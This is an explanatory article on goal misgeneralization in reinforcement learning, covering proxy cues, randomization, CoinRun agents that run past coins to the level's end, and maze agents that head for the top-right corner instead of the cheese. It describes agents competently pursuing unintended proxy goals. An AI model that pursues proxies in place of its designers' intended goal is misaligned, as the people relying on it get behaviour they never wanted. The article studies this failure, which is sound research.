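# When randomizing one cue leaves an agent following another

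## Proxies, randomization, and what counts as one cue replacing another

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. It can happen because several goals often fit the training equally well. In a simple computer game, for example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese in a maze. In every training level, the cheese is a yellow wedge in the top-right corner. A mouse that heads for yellow things, one that heads for wedges and one that heads for the top-right corner will all run to the same square and collect the same reward.

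A cue is any observable feature that predicts reward in training (or, for an image classifier, the correct label). The three cues in this game are colour, shape and position. Suppose the designer's intended goal is for the mouse to go to wedges, whatever their colour or position. Colour and position are then proxies, meaning unintended cues that lead to high reward in training but not to the intended goal elsewhere. A common remedy for a proxy is to vary it across training levels until it no longer predicts reward, and scattering the cheese around the maze does this for position. But yellow still predicts reward as well as before, so the mouse could stop following position and follow colour instead.

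### How these agents train

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and sometimes receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) towards whatever led to more reward. Many of the agents used to study goal misgeneralization receive only pixels as input. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games in which each observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and the agent picks one of 15 actions. The neural network gets no labels for objects such as walls or cheese, so it has to form its own features from the image. The reward is a single number, with no record of which feature led to it.

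Procedural generation builds each level by algorithm, so layouts rarely repeat. Procgen's generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, to prevent agents from memorizing levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit strongly to small sets of levels and needed to train on as many as 10,000 before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

Randomization has a separate history in robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains why this works. An image depends on relevant properties *x*, such as an object's pose, and irrelevant properties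 *e*, such as its texture. Training minimizes the average error over many combinations of the two. If the correct answer is independent of *e*, this pushes the network towards predictions that ignore *e*. The argument applies only to properties the designer varies. If every piece of cheese in the simulator is yellow, the argument gives no reason to expect the network to ignore the cheese's colour.

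"Domain randomization" is also used more loosely to mean training on levels drawn from any fixed distribution. This includes a distribution that puts the cheese in the corner 999 times out of 1,000, which barely weakens the link between corner and reward. The narrower sense, varying a feature so that it stops predicting reward, is the one that matters for cues.

### Two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization

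*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, an agent trained to collect a coin ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere. Under the paper's definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its path looks more like goal-seeking than like the output of an arbitrary policy. A mouse that finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner meets both conditions, while one that gets stuck against a wall meets only the first.

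Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise it fails for lack of ability. They also stressed that the problem can arise even when the reward is correct throughout training.

Langosco and colleagues named two prerequisites for an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. An agent without these skills tends to memorize sequences of moves and fail when anything changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not at test. Even when both conditions hold, the agent might still learn the intended goal.

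Which goal an agent learns depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to learn some cues before others. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or are achieved more often along the way. Chance also matters, since two networks with different random starting weights can learn different solutions. In a 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, two summer-school participants conjectured that agents usually learn the simplest goal compatible with training, because it fixes fewer of the network's parameters and so occupies a larger region of the space that training searches. They ran no experiments, and a commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more.

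Procedural generation alone does not help with any of this, because it supplies the first prerequisite and leaves the second unchanged. If a generator builds a million mazes with different layouts but puts the cheese in the top-right corner of each, a mouse that runs to the corner earns full reward every time. The varied layouts make the mouse a better navigator, which lets it pursue the wrong goal competently. In the original Procgen maze, the cheese lies at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues created the proxy by fixing the cheese in the corner while the layouts still varied, and they concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

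To steer an agent away from a proxy, training needs distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this distinction. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so the level gives the agent no reason to abandon the proxy.

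A few distinguishing levels may not be enough either. Suppose they make up a share α of training and the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training could end with the proxy-following agent. This proves that the outcome is possible but not how likely it is, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of the theory.

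### Four outcomes of scattering the cheese

Now the designer moves the cheese to a random square in each level. Colour and shape stay as they were.

The mouse may learn the intended goal and go to wedges. Training reward cannot confirm this, because being yellow and being wedge-shaped still predict reward equally well. This is residual ambiguity, an example of the general point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that two goals can produce identical behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. Finding out which goal the mouse learned requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses situations that training did not contain, such as a red wedge down one passage and a yellow ball down another.

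A second possibility is proxy substitution, in which the mouse comes to rely more on yellow because position no longer predicts reward. This is plausible because, while the corner predicts reward perfectly, a network that has learned to use it gains little from learning anything else. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in agents trained on one coloured shape and then on another. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Removing the established cue might therefore strengthen the suppressed one, but this is an extrapolation, because Brown and Young changed the target between stages and did not randomize a cue.

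Alternatively, the mouse may have learned to rely on both cues in the original game, following the corner whenever the two conflicted. Scattering the cheese would then remove the corner's stronger pull and reveal yellow's weaker one, which has not changed. To an observer, this would look the same as substitution, because the mouse used to run to the corner and now runs to the yellow ball.

Finally, an agent can keep following the old proxy because the randomization was partial. The designer may have moved the cheese in only some of the levels, or only a few squares from the corner, so position still gives some information about reward. Alavi measured the effect of partial randomization in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), using image classifiers that had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues. Accuracy on the hardest group of test images was 70.9% when Alavi randomized all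 four cues in every training image, but 40.3% when half the training images kept their original cues. In the second case, the networks still relied slightly on each cue.

Nothing stops these outcomes from mixing. A mouse could keep a faint pull towards the corner while leaning harder on yellow than before.

### A matched comparison

Call the randomized cue A and the other cue B. To show that B has replaced A, an experimenter needs two groups of agents with the same architecture, the same amount of training and the same levels in every respect but one: in one group A varies at random, in the other it does not. The experimenter then measures reliance on B in both groups. Substitution means that reliance on B is higher where A varies. Watching the second group alone, and seeing it follow B, cannot establish that. For the mouse, A is position, B is yellow, and the outcomes leave these traces:

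| Outcome | Pull to the corner once the cheese moves | Reliance on yellow in agents with fixed cheese | Reliance on yellow in agents with scattered cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal learned | None | Any level | None |
| Proxy substitution | Weaker or gone | Low or moderate | Higher than with fixed cheese |
| Existing proxy becomes visible | Weaker or gone | Already substantial | About the same |
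| Old proxy survives | Still present | Any level | Any level |

Reliance on a cue is hard to measure. Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and counted which one the agent reached first over 100 episodes. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured how far an image classifier's accuracy fell when one cue was misleading, and compared the drop with that of a conventionally trained classifier. Both methods measure final choices, which can change even when reliance on B does not.

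Alavi showed how with a model simple enough to work by hand. The classifier adds up weighted votes from the cues, and a cue that agrees with the correct label with probability ρ gets weight ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). In one example, the intended cue agrees 80% of the time, which gives it a weight of 1.39. Three proxies agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time, for weights of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. If only the 88% proxy points the wrong way on an image, the total is 1.39 + 2.94 + 0.41 − 1.99, or about 2.7. The total is positive, so the classifier gets the image right. If the 95% proxy is randomized in training, its weight drops to zero. The total becomes 1.39 + 0.41 − 1.99, or about −0.2, and the classifier gets the same image wrong.

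The classifier's weight on the 88% proxy was 1.99 both before and after, so it did not start relying more on that proxy, although accuracy alone would suggest it did. Another proxy had happened to outweigh the 88% proxy and no longer does, which Alavi calls loss of accidental support. A fall in accuracy on images where B misleads is therefore not by itself evidence of substitution.

It is better to change only B and measure how far the network's output moves, whether or not its decision flips. When Alavi gave networks eight redundant cues, changing one of them rarely flipped a decision, because the other seven still supported the original one. Counting flips detected no cues in three of five training runs, while measuring the size of the output change detected all eight. The same problem arises with the mouse. If it passes a yellow ball on its way to the corner, it may be indifferent to yellow,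 or it may be drawn to yellow but more strongly to the corner. To tell which, an experimenter could look at the probabilities the network assigns to each move, or test the mouse at a junction where both passages lead equally well towards the corner.

Randomizing some cues does sometimes increase a network's use of another. In one of Alavi's five runs on the cat and dog pictures, the network at first made almost no use of a faint striped pattern. Changing the stripes moved its output by 0.08 on average, and by 2.97 after Alavi had randomized other cues and retrained. One run is weak evidence for a general tendency. Comparing single runs can also mislead, because the overall scale of the networks' outputs varied about fivefold from run to run with Alavi's original cue strengths, so a larger number could reflect a larger scale. A matched comparison therefore needs several runs on each side.

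### A proxy depends on what the designer wanted

All of this assumed that the designer wanted wedges. If the designer had wanted yellow things, shape would be the proxy, and a mouse that chose the yellow ball over the red wedge would be behaving as intended. The network, its training and its behaviour could be identical in both cases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow line and found that it usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They called this goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to pursue lines.

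Alavi proved a small theorem to the same effect. It concerns a classifier trained on data in which two cues both predict the label, then tested on inputs where the cues disagree. Its accuracy if the first cue is the intended one and its accuracy if the second is always add up to 100%, so a classifier that scores 90% on one reading scores 10% on the other. The training data fit both readings equally well, so the designer has to supply something extra to establish which cue is intended, such as levels in which yellow and wedge-shaped no longer occur together and only one of them is rewarded.

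## CoinRun: placing the coin at random

In CoinRun, an agent trained to collect a coin ran to the end of the level without it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the resulting agents missed it far less often. This is one of the most encouraging results for randomization, but it is harder to tell whether those agents learned the intended goal, because "the end of the level" turned out to cover more than one proxy, and an agent could follow any of several features of the coin.

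### The game and the failure

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, worth 10 points in the Procgen version. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The terrain changes from level to level but the coin's position does not, so collecting the coin, reaching the end wall and moving as far right as possible all earn the same reward.

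Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. Across ten random seeds, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way. In one level, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind the agent.

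### Random coins in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with a different probability, from 0 to 20%, that the coin in a training level was placed at random. They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels ran to the end without the coin much less often, and more randomization reduced these failures further. An earlier version of the study, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), found the same pattern with shares up to 10%. adamShimi, commenting on the accompanying forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), noted that randomizing 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third.

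An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would collect it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so they may have had a weak tendency to go towards the coin even without randomization. Shah and colleagues found no sign of this tendency when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds. Their fixed-coin agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

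An agent can earn a large part of its score by reaching coins accidentally. Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 random-coin levels, while a script that switched at random between running right and two other rightward moves collected it 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points could come simply from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it might get stuck. Hiding the coin from the same agent is a better control than a script, because the agent's skill stays the same.

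Armstrong and colleagues noted that their score was quite different from Langosco and colleagues' because the two teams used different baselines. Keshari (2026) found in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that pressing buttons at random earns 3.28 points out of 10 on ordinary CoinRun levels, which means reaching the coin about a third of the time. Keshari's briefly trained agents scored 5.72 when they drew each move from their own probabilities, but only 3.57 when they always took the most probable move. A coin rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline measured on the same levels and without knowing how the agent picked its moves.

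Accidental coin collection also makes the 2% result more surprising. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in 55% of random-coin levels. If those levels make up 2% of training, the agent loses 0.45 × 0.02, or about 0.9%, of the available reward. This estimate is rough because the 55% comes from a different team's script, but it suggests that a small loss was enough to change what the agents learned. It does not give a general threshold, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues later found that agents in grid worlds could keep following a proxy when levels that distinguished it from the intended goal were rare.

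As adamShimi remarked, it took few counterexamples to stop agents from simply moving right. This result also does not fit easily with Koch and colleagues' suggestion that agents learn to move right because that policy is so simple to carry out. Finding and reaching a coin is much more complicated, so one might expect agents to need many counterexamples before they switched.

### Deaths, misses and a replication

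Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. In a goal failure, it reaches the end without the coin. They measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and goal failures on the test levels, so adding the two rates does not give the share of coins missed on either set of levels.

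Separating capability failures from goal failures makes sense, because an agent that falls into lava early reveals little about where it was heading. But an agent that dies on a test level never reaches the end, so it does not count as a goal failure, and the goal-failure rate could fall simply because agents die more often. This was a concern in the 2021 results, where capability failures rose as random coins became more common. adamShimi suggested that the agents had seen enough random coins to learn that running right was not sufficient, but too few to become good at anything more complicated.

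Shah and colleagues' replication avoids this problem because it measured reward, which an agent earns only by collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues had put the coin anywhere in a few levels, whereas Shah and colleagues varied its position a little throughout training. In one condition, the coin was always at the end of the level or 10% or 20% of the level's length short of it. Agents trained this way later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

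Both studies compare agents whose training differed mainly in where the coin appeared, and in both, agents relied more on the coin when its position varied. In Shah and colleagues' version, hiding the coin had made almost no difference to the fixed-coin agent, so it is unlikely that the agent's tendency to move right was masking a strong attraction to the coin. Varying the coin's position seems to have increased reliance on it because moving right was no longer enough to find the reward.

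### The end wall and moving right

Langosco and colleagues described the original agent's proxy as moving right, but acknowledged that its behaviour also fitted other goals, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall. To investigate, they studied the two parts of the agent's network, the actor and the critic, separately.

The actor gives a probability for each possible move, and these probabilities control the character. The critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. During training, the algorithm compares what happened with the critic's prediction. It makes the actor more likely to repeat a move that turned out better than predicted, and less likely to repeat one that turned out worse. The critic thus affects what the actor learns. But jbkjr and Langosco pointed out that the agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose its moves, so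 the actor can give a high probability to a move that the critic rates poorly.

To see what influenced the critic, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

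Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each part of the image affects the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of images because the maps did not reliably show whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, so the researchers considered only the size of the effect. The maps suggested that the wall mattered more than the coin, but could not rule out that the coin mattered too.

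In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had earlier found features in a CoinRun agent's network that detected objects in the game. In their analysis, the coin appeared to raise the critic's value estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved, the coin generally no longer contributed positive value. A single feature had clearly detected the coin in its usual place, but after the move coins appeared in several features, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results "somewhat inconclusive". Jacob Hilton commented that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the new levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the coin's position was not the only change.

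If the network recognizes a coin partly from its surroundings, an agent trained with fixed coins might ignore one in the middle of a level partly because it doesn't recognize it. Random placement could help both by teaching the network to detect coins against any background and by making the coin a better guide to reward than the right-hand end. The sweep does not separate these two effects.

Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it, and found that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, so the critic favoured being at the wall. If the actor had shared this preference, the agent should have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the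 actor favoured moving right.

The agent had never had a reason to learn to stop at the wall, because taking the coin there always ended the level. The test shows that the actor did not stop when it reached the wall, but this does not rule out that the wall influenced it in other ways, such as when to jump.

The actor and critic can differ because the actor is trained to choose actions and the critic to predict reward. In the original game, moving right and jumping when necessary works almost everywhere, so the actor needs little information about how far away the end is. Reward is more certain once the character has passed the obstacles, and the end wall is a good sign that it has, so the wall helps the critic predict reward.

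Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of specialization in Procgen agents. They compared networks whose actor and critic share early layers with networks that keep the two separate. Separating them increased the information about which move the agent had made by 23% in the actor's internal features and reduced it by 48% in the critic's. Information about which training level the agent was in rose by 35% in the critic's features and fell by 20% in the actor's. This supports the idea that the two jobs benefit from different information, but it does not directly explain the CoinRun result, because Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared their image-processing layers. Their agent shows that an actor and critic can follow different proxies even when they start from the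 same features.

Langosco and colleagues observed that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values. A designer who checked only the critic, and found that it valued coins wherever they were, could still have an agent that ran past them. Langosco and colleagues did not report the coin comparison or the permeable-wall test for the agents trained with random coins, so it is unclear whether randomization removed the mismatch between actor and critic.

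### What the agents may be following now

Agents can learn to reach randomly placed coins when only 2% of training levels contain them, but they may still tend to move right. In nearly all the other levels, the coin is at the end. Even if every coin were placed at random, the character would still start at the left, so moving right would usually bring it closer to the coin. An agent could therefore run right until it saw a coin and only then head for it. This would be a good strategy for collecting coins in CoinRun, but the agent would still be relying partly on the old proxy of moving right. Starting the character in the middle of a level, with the coin to its left and out of view, would test whether the agent searches in both directions.

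Randomizing the coin's position leaves it unclear whether the agent recognizes the coin by its colour, its shape or its being the only such object in the level. Langosco and colleagues report no test, in their paper or its appendix, of which of these features the retrained agents used. Shah and colleagues' invisible coin cannot separate them, because hiding the coin removes all its visible features at once.

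Other CoinRun studies have the same limitation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used the fixed-coin and random-coin versions to study when an agent should ask a supervisor for help. Instead of rewarding agents for finding random coins, Armstrong and colleagues used images from 50 unrewarded random-coin levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the coin by comparing two images. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. This choice distinguished the coin from the right-hand end of the level, but it didn't distinguish the coin's colour from its shape.

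The CoinRun experiments don't show whether an agent that goes to a coin is following its colour or its shape. As with the mouse's cheese, a choice between a red coin and a yellow object of another shape would separate the two. Brown and Young have since separated colour from shape in mazes. Adding a second, identical coin to CoinRun would show whether it matters that there is only one. Agents trained with fixed coins would need the same tests, to show whether randomizing the coin's position changed the results.

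## Cheese mazes: widening the area where the cheese appears

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues put the coin anywhere, but only in a small share of training levels. In a maze game, they instead moved the cheese in every level but kept it near the top-right corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. Another team later studied one of these agents and found that it sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, depending on where the cheese was.

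### From one square to a region

The mazes range from 3 × 3 squares to 25 × 25, and none has loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the network sees the whole maze at once. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to that corner.

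Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, placing the cheese at random within a square region in the top-right corner. The region's sides ranged from 1 to 16 squares long, depending on the agent. They then tested every agent on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions scored better, but the improvement was gradual, and the researchers found it "somewhat surprising" that agents kept heading for the corner even when it was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese's location.

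As the region widens, the corner square soon predicts the cheese's exact position very poorly. With a 5 × 5 region, even if walls fill half of the 25 squares, a mouse that always stopped at the corner square would find the cheese in fewer than one large maze in ten. But that region covers only 4% of a 25 × 25 maze, so a mouse that heads for the upper right is still almost always heading for the cheese. A 10 × 10 region covers 16% of the largest maze, and a 15 × 15 region covers 36%. The region can cover all of a small maze, so an agent trained with a 5 × 5 region does see some mazes in which the cheese can be anywhere, but these are all tiny.

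The old proxy thus persisted much more than in CoinRun, where random coins in 2% of levels were enough to weaken it, possibly because a coin in the middle of a level makes running to the end badly wrong, while cheese three squares from the corner makes only the last few steps wrong. Distance can't fully explain this, though, because Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins only slightly short of the end. It may also matter that a character running right passes close to most coins, whereas a mouse often has to turn away from the corner at a fork to reach the cheese.

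### Decision squares

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, took the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a 5 × 5 cheese region and looked for patterns in when it went to the cheese. In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so a mouse that reaches it could have been heading for either one. The team used only mazes with a decision square, the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate.

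The team generated 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the 5 × 5 region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, even though it had never seen cheese so far from the corner in a large maze. This figure doesn't exactly measure which way the mouse turned at the decision square, because the team recorded only whether it reached the cheese during the run. A mouse that set off towards the corner and later wandered back would count as a success.

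Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from each maze's layout whether the mouse would get the cheese, using logistic regression. This method multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They penalized large weights in a way that tends to set the weights of uninformative measurements to zero. They fitted the model on 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits.

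Six of the eleven candidate measurements predicted the outcome better on their own than always guessing "cheese", which is right 71.4% of the time. Many of the six overlapped, so the team kept the three whose weights stayed negative regardless of which others it included. A negative weight means the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as the distance grows. Together, the three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, making nearly two-fifths fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

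| Distance | Accuracy using only this distance | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. A forum post by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), also titled *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, described two mazes that illustrate this. The mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but would not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in the other. These examples are useful because distance from the corner partly reflects maze size, which was not among the eleven measurements. Cheese can lie far from the corner only in a large maze.

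The forum post came before the paper, and its figures differ slightly. For the post, the team fitted the regression on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more, with an accuracy of 83.3% against a baseline of 69.1%. They also included a fourth measurement, the distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region, and its weight was positive. Taken literally, this meant that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the region. The team had expected the opposite, and the measurement on its own showed the opposite.

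Dan Braun warned in a comment on the post that when measurements are correlated, even the sign of a weight can be misleading. If two distances rise and fall together, a regression can split their effect between them in many ways, including a large negative weight on one and a positive weight on the other. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) responded with a longer analysis in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, which the paper later used. They fitted the regression on thousands of random splits and on 200 random subsets of the measurements, and checked which weights changed sign. The fourth measurement turned out to be an artefact, while the signs of the other three were stable or nearly stable.

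### Path length and straight-line distance

Unsurprisingly, the mouse is less likely to fetch cheese that is many steps away. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so distant cheese is worth less than near cheese. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so twenty extra steps lower the cheese's value by only about 2%. Longer routes also give the mouse more chances to go wrong, since its moves are partly random.

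If a wall separates the mouse from the cheese, the straight-line distance may be two squares while the route takes twenty steps. An agent that assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounted both by the time needed to reach them, would be affected by the twenty steps but not by the two squares. If two mazes have equally long routes but the mouse more often gets the cheese that looks closer, this discounting cannot explain the difference. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it.

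If this is right, closeness on the screen is itself a proxy. In training, cheese that was a few steps away was necessarily also close on the screen, so training did little to teach the network to tell the two apart. Grietzer and Turner suggested that the network had learned several versions of "close", each of which had accompanied reward.

The statistical support is thin, however. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and dropping either one costs the regression less than a percentage point. When Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance cost nothing at all. They called their evidence for it weak, and Turner would no longer have made it a headline result. The paper is more confident in its main text than this record seems to justify. (One of its tables also prints the weight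 as positive, in a regression on six measurements, but the forum post gives the same number with a minus sign, which fits the paper's statement that the sign never changed.)

Editing mazes by hand gave clearer evidence about route length. When Grietzer and Turner lengthened the route to the cheese and kept every straight-line distance the same, the mouse became reliably less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the mouse's first move at the decision square, so the extra chances to go astray on a longer route cannot explain the result. Similar edits to straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

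### The agents trained with other regions

Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on thirteen agents, one for each region size from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes per agent. The weights on the cheese's distance from the corner and on the number of steps to the cheese were negative for all thirteen. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one. The first two effects therefore seem to be general among agents trained this way, while the effect of straight-line distance is doubtful here too.

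The agents trained with 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so the team left them out. The comparison is close to matched, because the agents differed only in where the cheese appeared. Agents trained with wider regions relied more on the cheese, which is the intended goal here. But each size had only one agent, and a strong pull to the corner could have hidden a weaker attraction to cheese.

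Even training with the largest region, 15 × 15, did not completely remove the agent's tendency to go toward the corner. In the comments on Grietzer and Turner's post, a reader predicted that this agent would get the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner, who had just posted Langosco and colleagues' plot of the results, answered "Nice prediction!" but had also found a few videos in which the agent missed the cheese and went somewhere up and to the right. If such failures are rare, the regression for this agent rests on very few of them, so the size of its weights means little.

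### A new proxy or a local attraction to cheese

The 5 × 5 result has two natural interpretations. The agent may have learned to go to the region around the corner instead of the exact corner, because the corner square had stopped predicting reward. Or it may have learned to go to cheese, but with an attraction that is strong only near the region where it found cheese in training.

A region proxy alone fits the evidence badly. It doesn't explain how the mouse finds the cheese within the region, which it does in nearly every training maze. It also predicts that the mouse will walk past cheese outside the region, but the mouse gets most of that cheese. Even when the mouse ignores the cheese, it doesn't always go to the region. In one maze that Turner and colleagues examined, it settled far below the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later decided that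 the agent's goals were more complicated than "get cheese" plus "go to the top right".

The evidence fits the second reading better. In a comment on the forum post, a member of the team mapped how often the mouse found the cheese at each position relative to the corner, using 10,000 mazes with decision squares. The mouse always found the cheese inside the 5 × 5 region and generally found it less often outside, though the relationship with distance was not linear. Grietzer and Turner saw no sharp threshold in the effect of distance, as one would expect if the agent's behaviour depended on how closely a maze resembled its training.

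They also explained how this could happen. In a large training maze, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same for most of the way, and they almost always separate inside the region. Training therefore rewards the mouse for choosing cheese over the corner only when the mouse, the cheese and the corner are all close together. An agent trained on such mazes might well choose cheese most readily when all three are close, and less readily as they get farther apart.

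However, "near" could mean near the corner or near the mouse. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) examined the second meaning by putting the same agent in a maze with no inner walls. When the cheese was in the top-right corner, the mouse moved decisively towards it from much of the maze, but not all of it. When the cheese was elsewhere, it affected the mouse's moves only when the mouse was fairly close. So cheese outside the training region also attracted the mouse, but over a limited range.

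The same experiment casts some doubt on the corner's role. With no walls and no cheese, the agent clearly preferred the upper right only near the edges and corners of the maze, and its moves in the middle followed no obvious direction. If it had learned a general rule of heading for the corner, it should have done so from anywhere in the maze. But the agent had trained only on mazes full of walls, so its behavior in an open space may be weak evidence of what it does in a corridor.

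The evidence fits a mixture better than either simple reading. The agent has some tendency to move up and to the right, left over from training, and some tendency to go to the cheese, which is stronger when the cheese is near the mouse or the corner. Randomization leaves the old proxy partly in place while increasing reliance on the intended goal. Mini and colleagues also found parts of the network that track the cheese's position, which supports the idea that the cheese has its own influence on the agent.

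Another comparison would be needed to show whether the region has fully become a proxy. The experimenter could put agents trained with 1 × 1 and 5 × 5 regions in ordinary mazes without cheese and record where each one stops. If the 1 × 1 agent always went to the corner square and the 5 × 5 agent went to any part of the region, the region would have replaced the exact corner as the second agent's proxy. If both went to the corner square, widening the region would have left the original proxy in place and only added an attraction to cheese.

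### Turner's argument against selection by reward

Turner drew a broader conclusion from the 5 × 5 agent in a comment on the forum post. People often describe reinforcement learning as selecting the policies that earn the most reward, with inductive bias determining which one is learned when several earn the same amount. The agent trained with cheese only in the corner fits this account, because going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward in training.

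With a 5 × 5 region, the two no longer tie in reward. Going to the corner often earns nothing, because the cheese may be several squares away, and a mouse that goes to the region still has to find the cheese there. Turner argued that if reward came first and inductive bias only broke ties, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese, but it did not. Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, each active in different situations, and that these did not all maximize reward on their own. Turner saw this as support for shard theory, the hypothesis that reward builds up many separate influences on an agent's decisions, each strongest in situations like those where it was rewarded.

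A commenter doubted that anyone held the view being criticized, because inductive bias clearly does more than break ties. If reward took absolute priority, training would produce a policy that memorized the training data, which nobody predicts.

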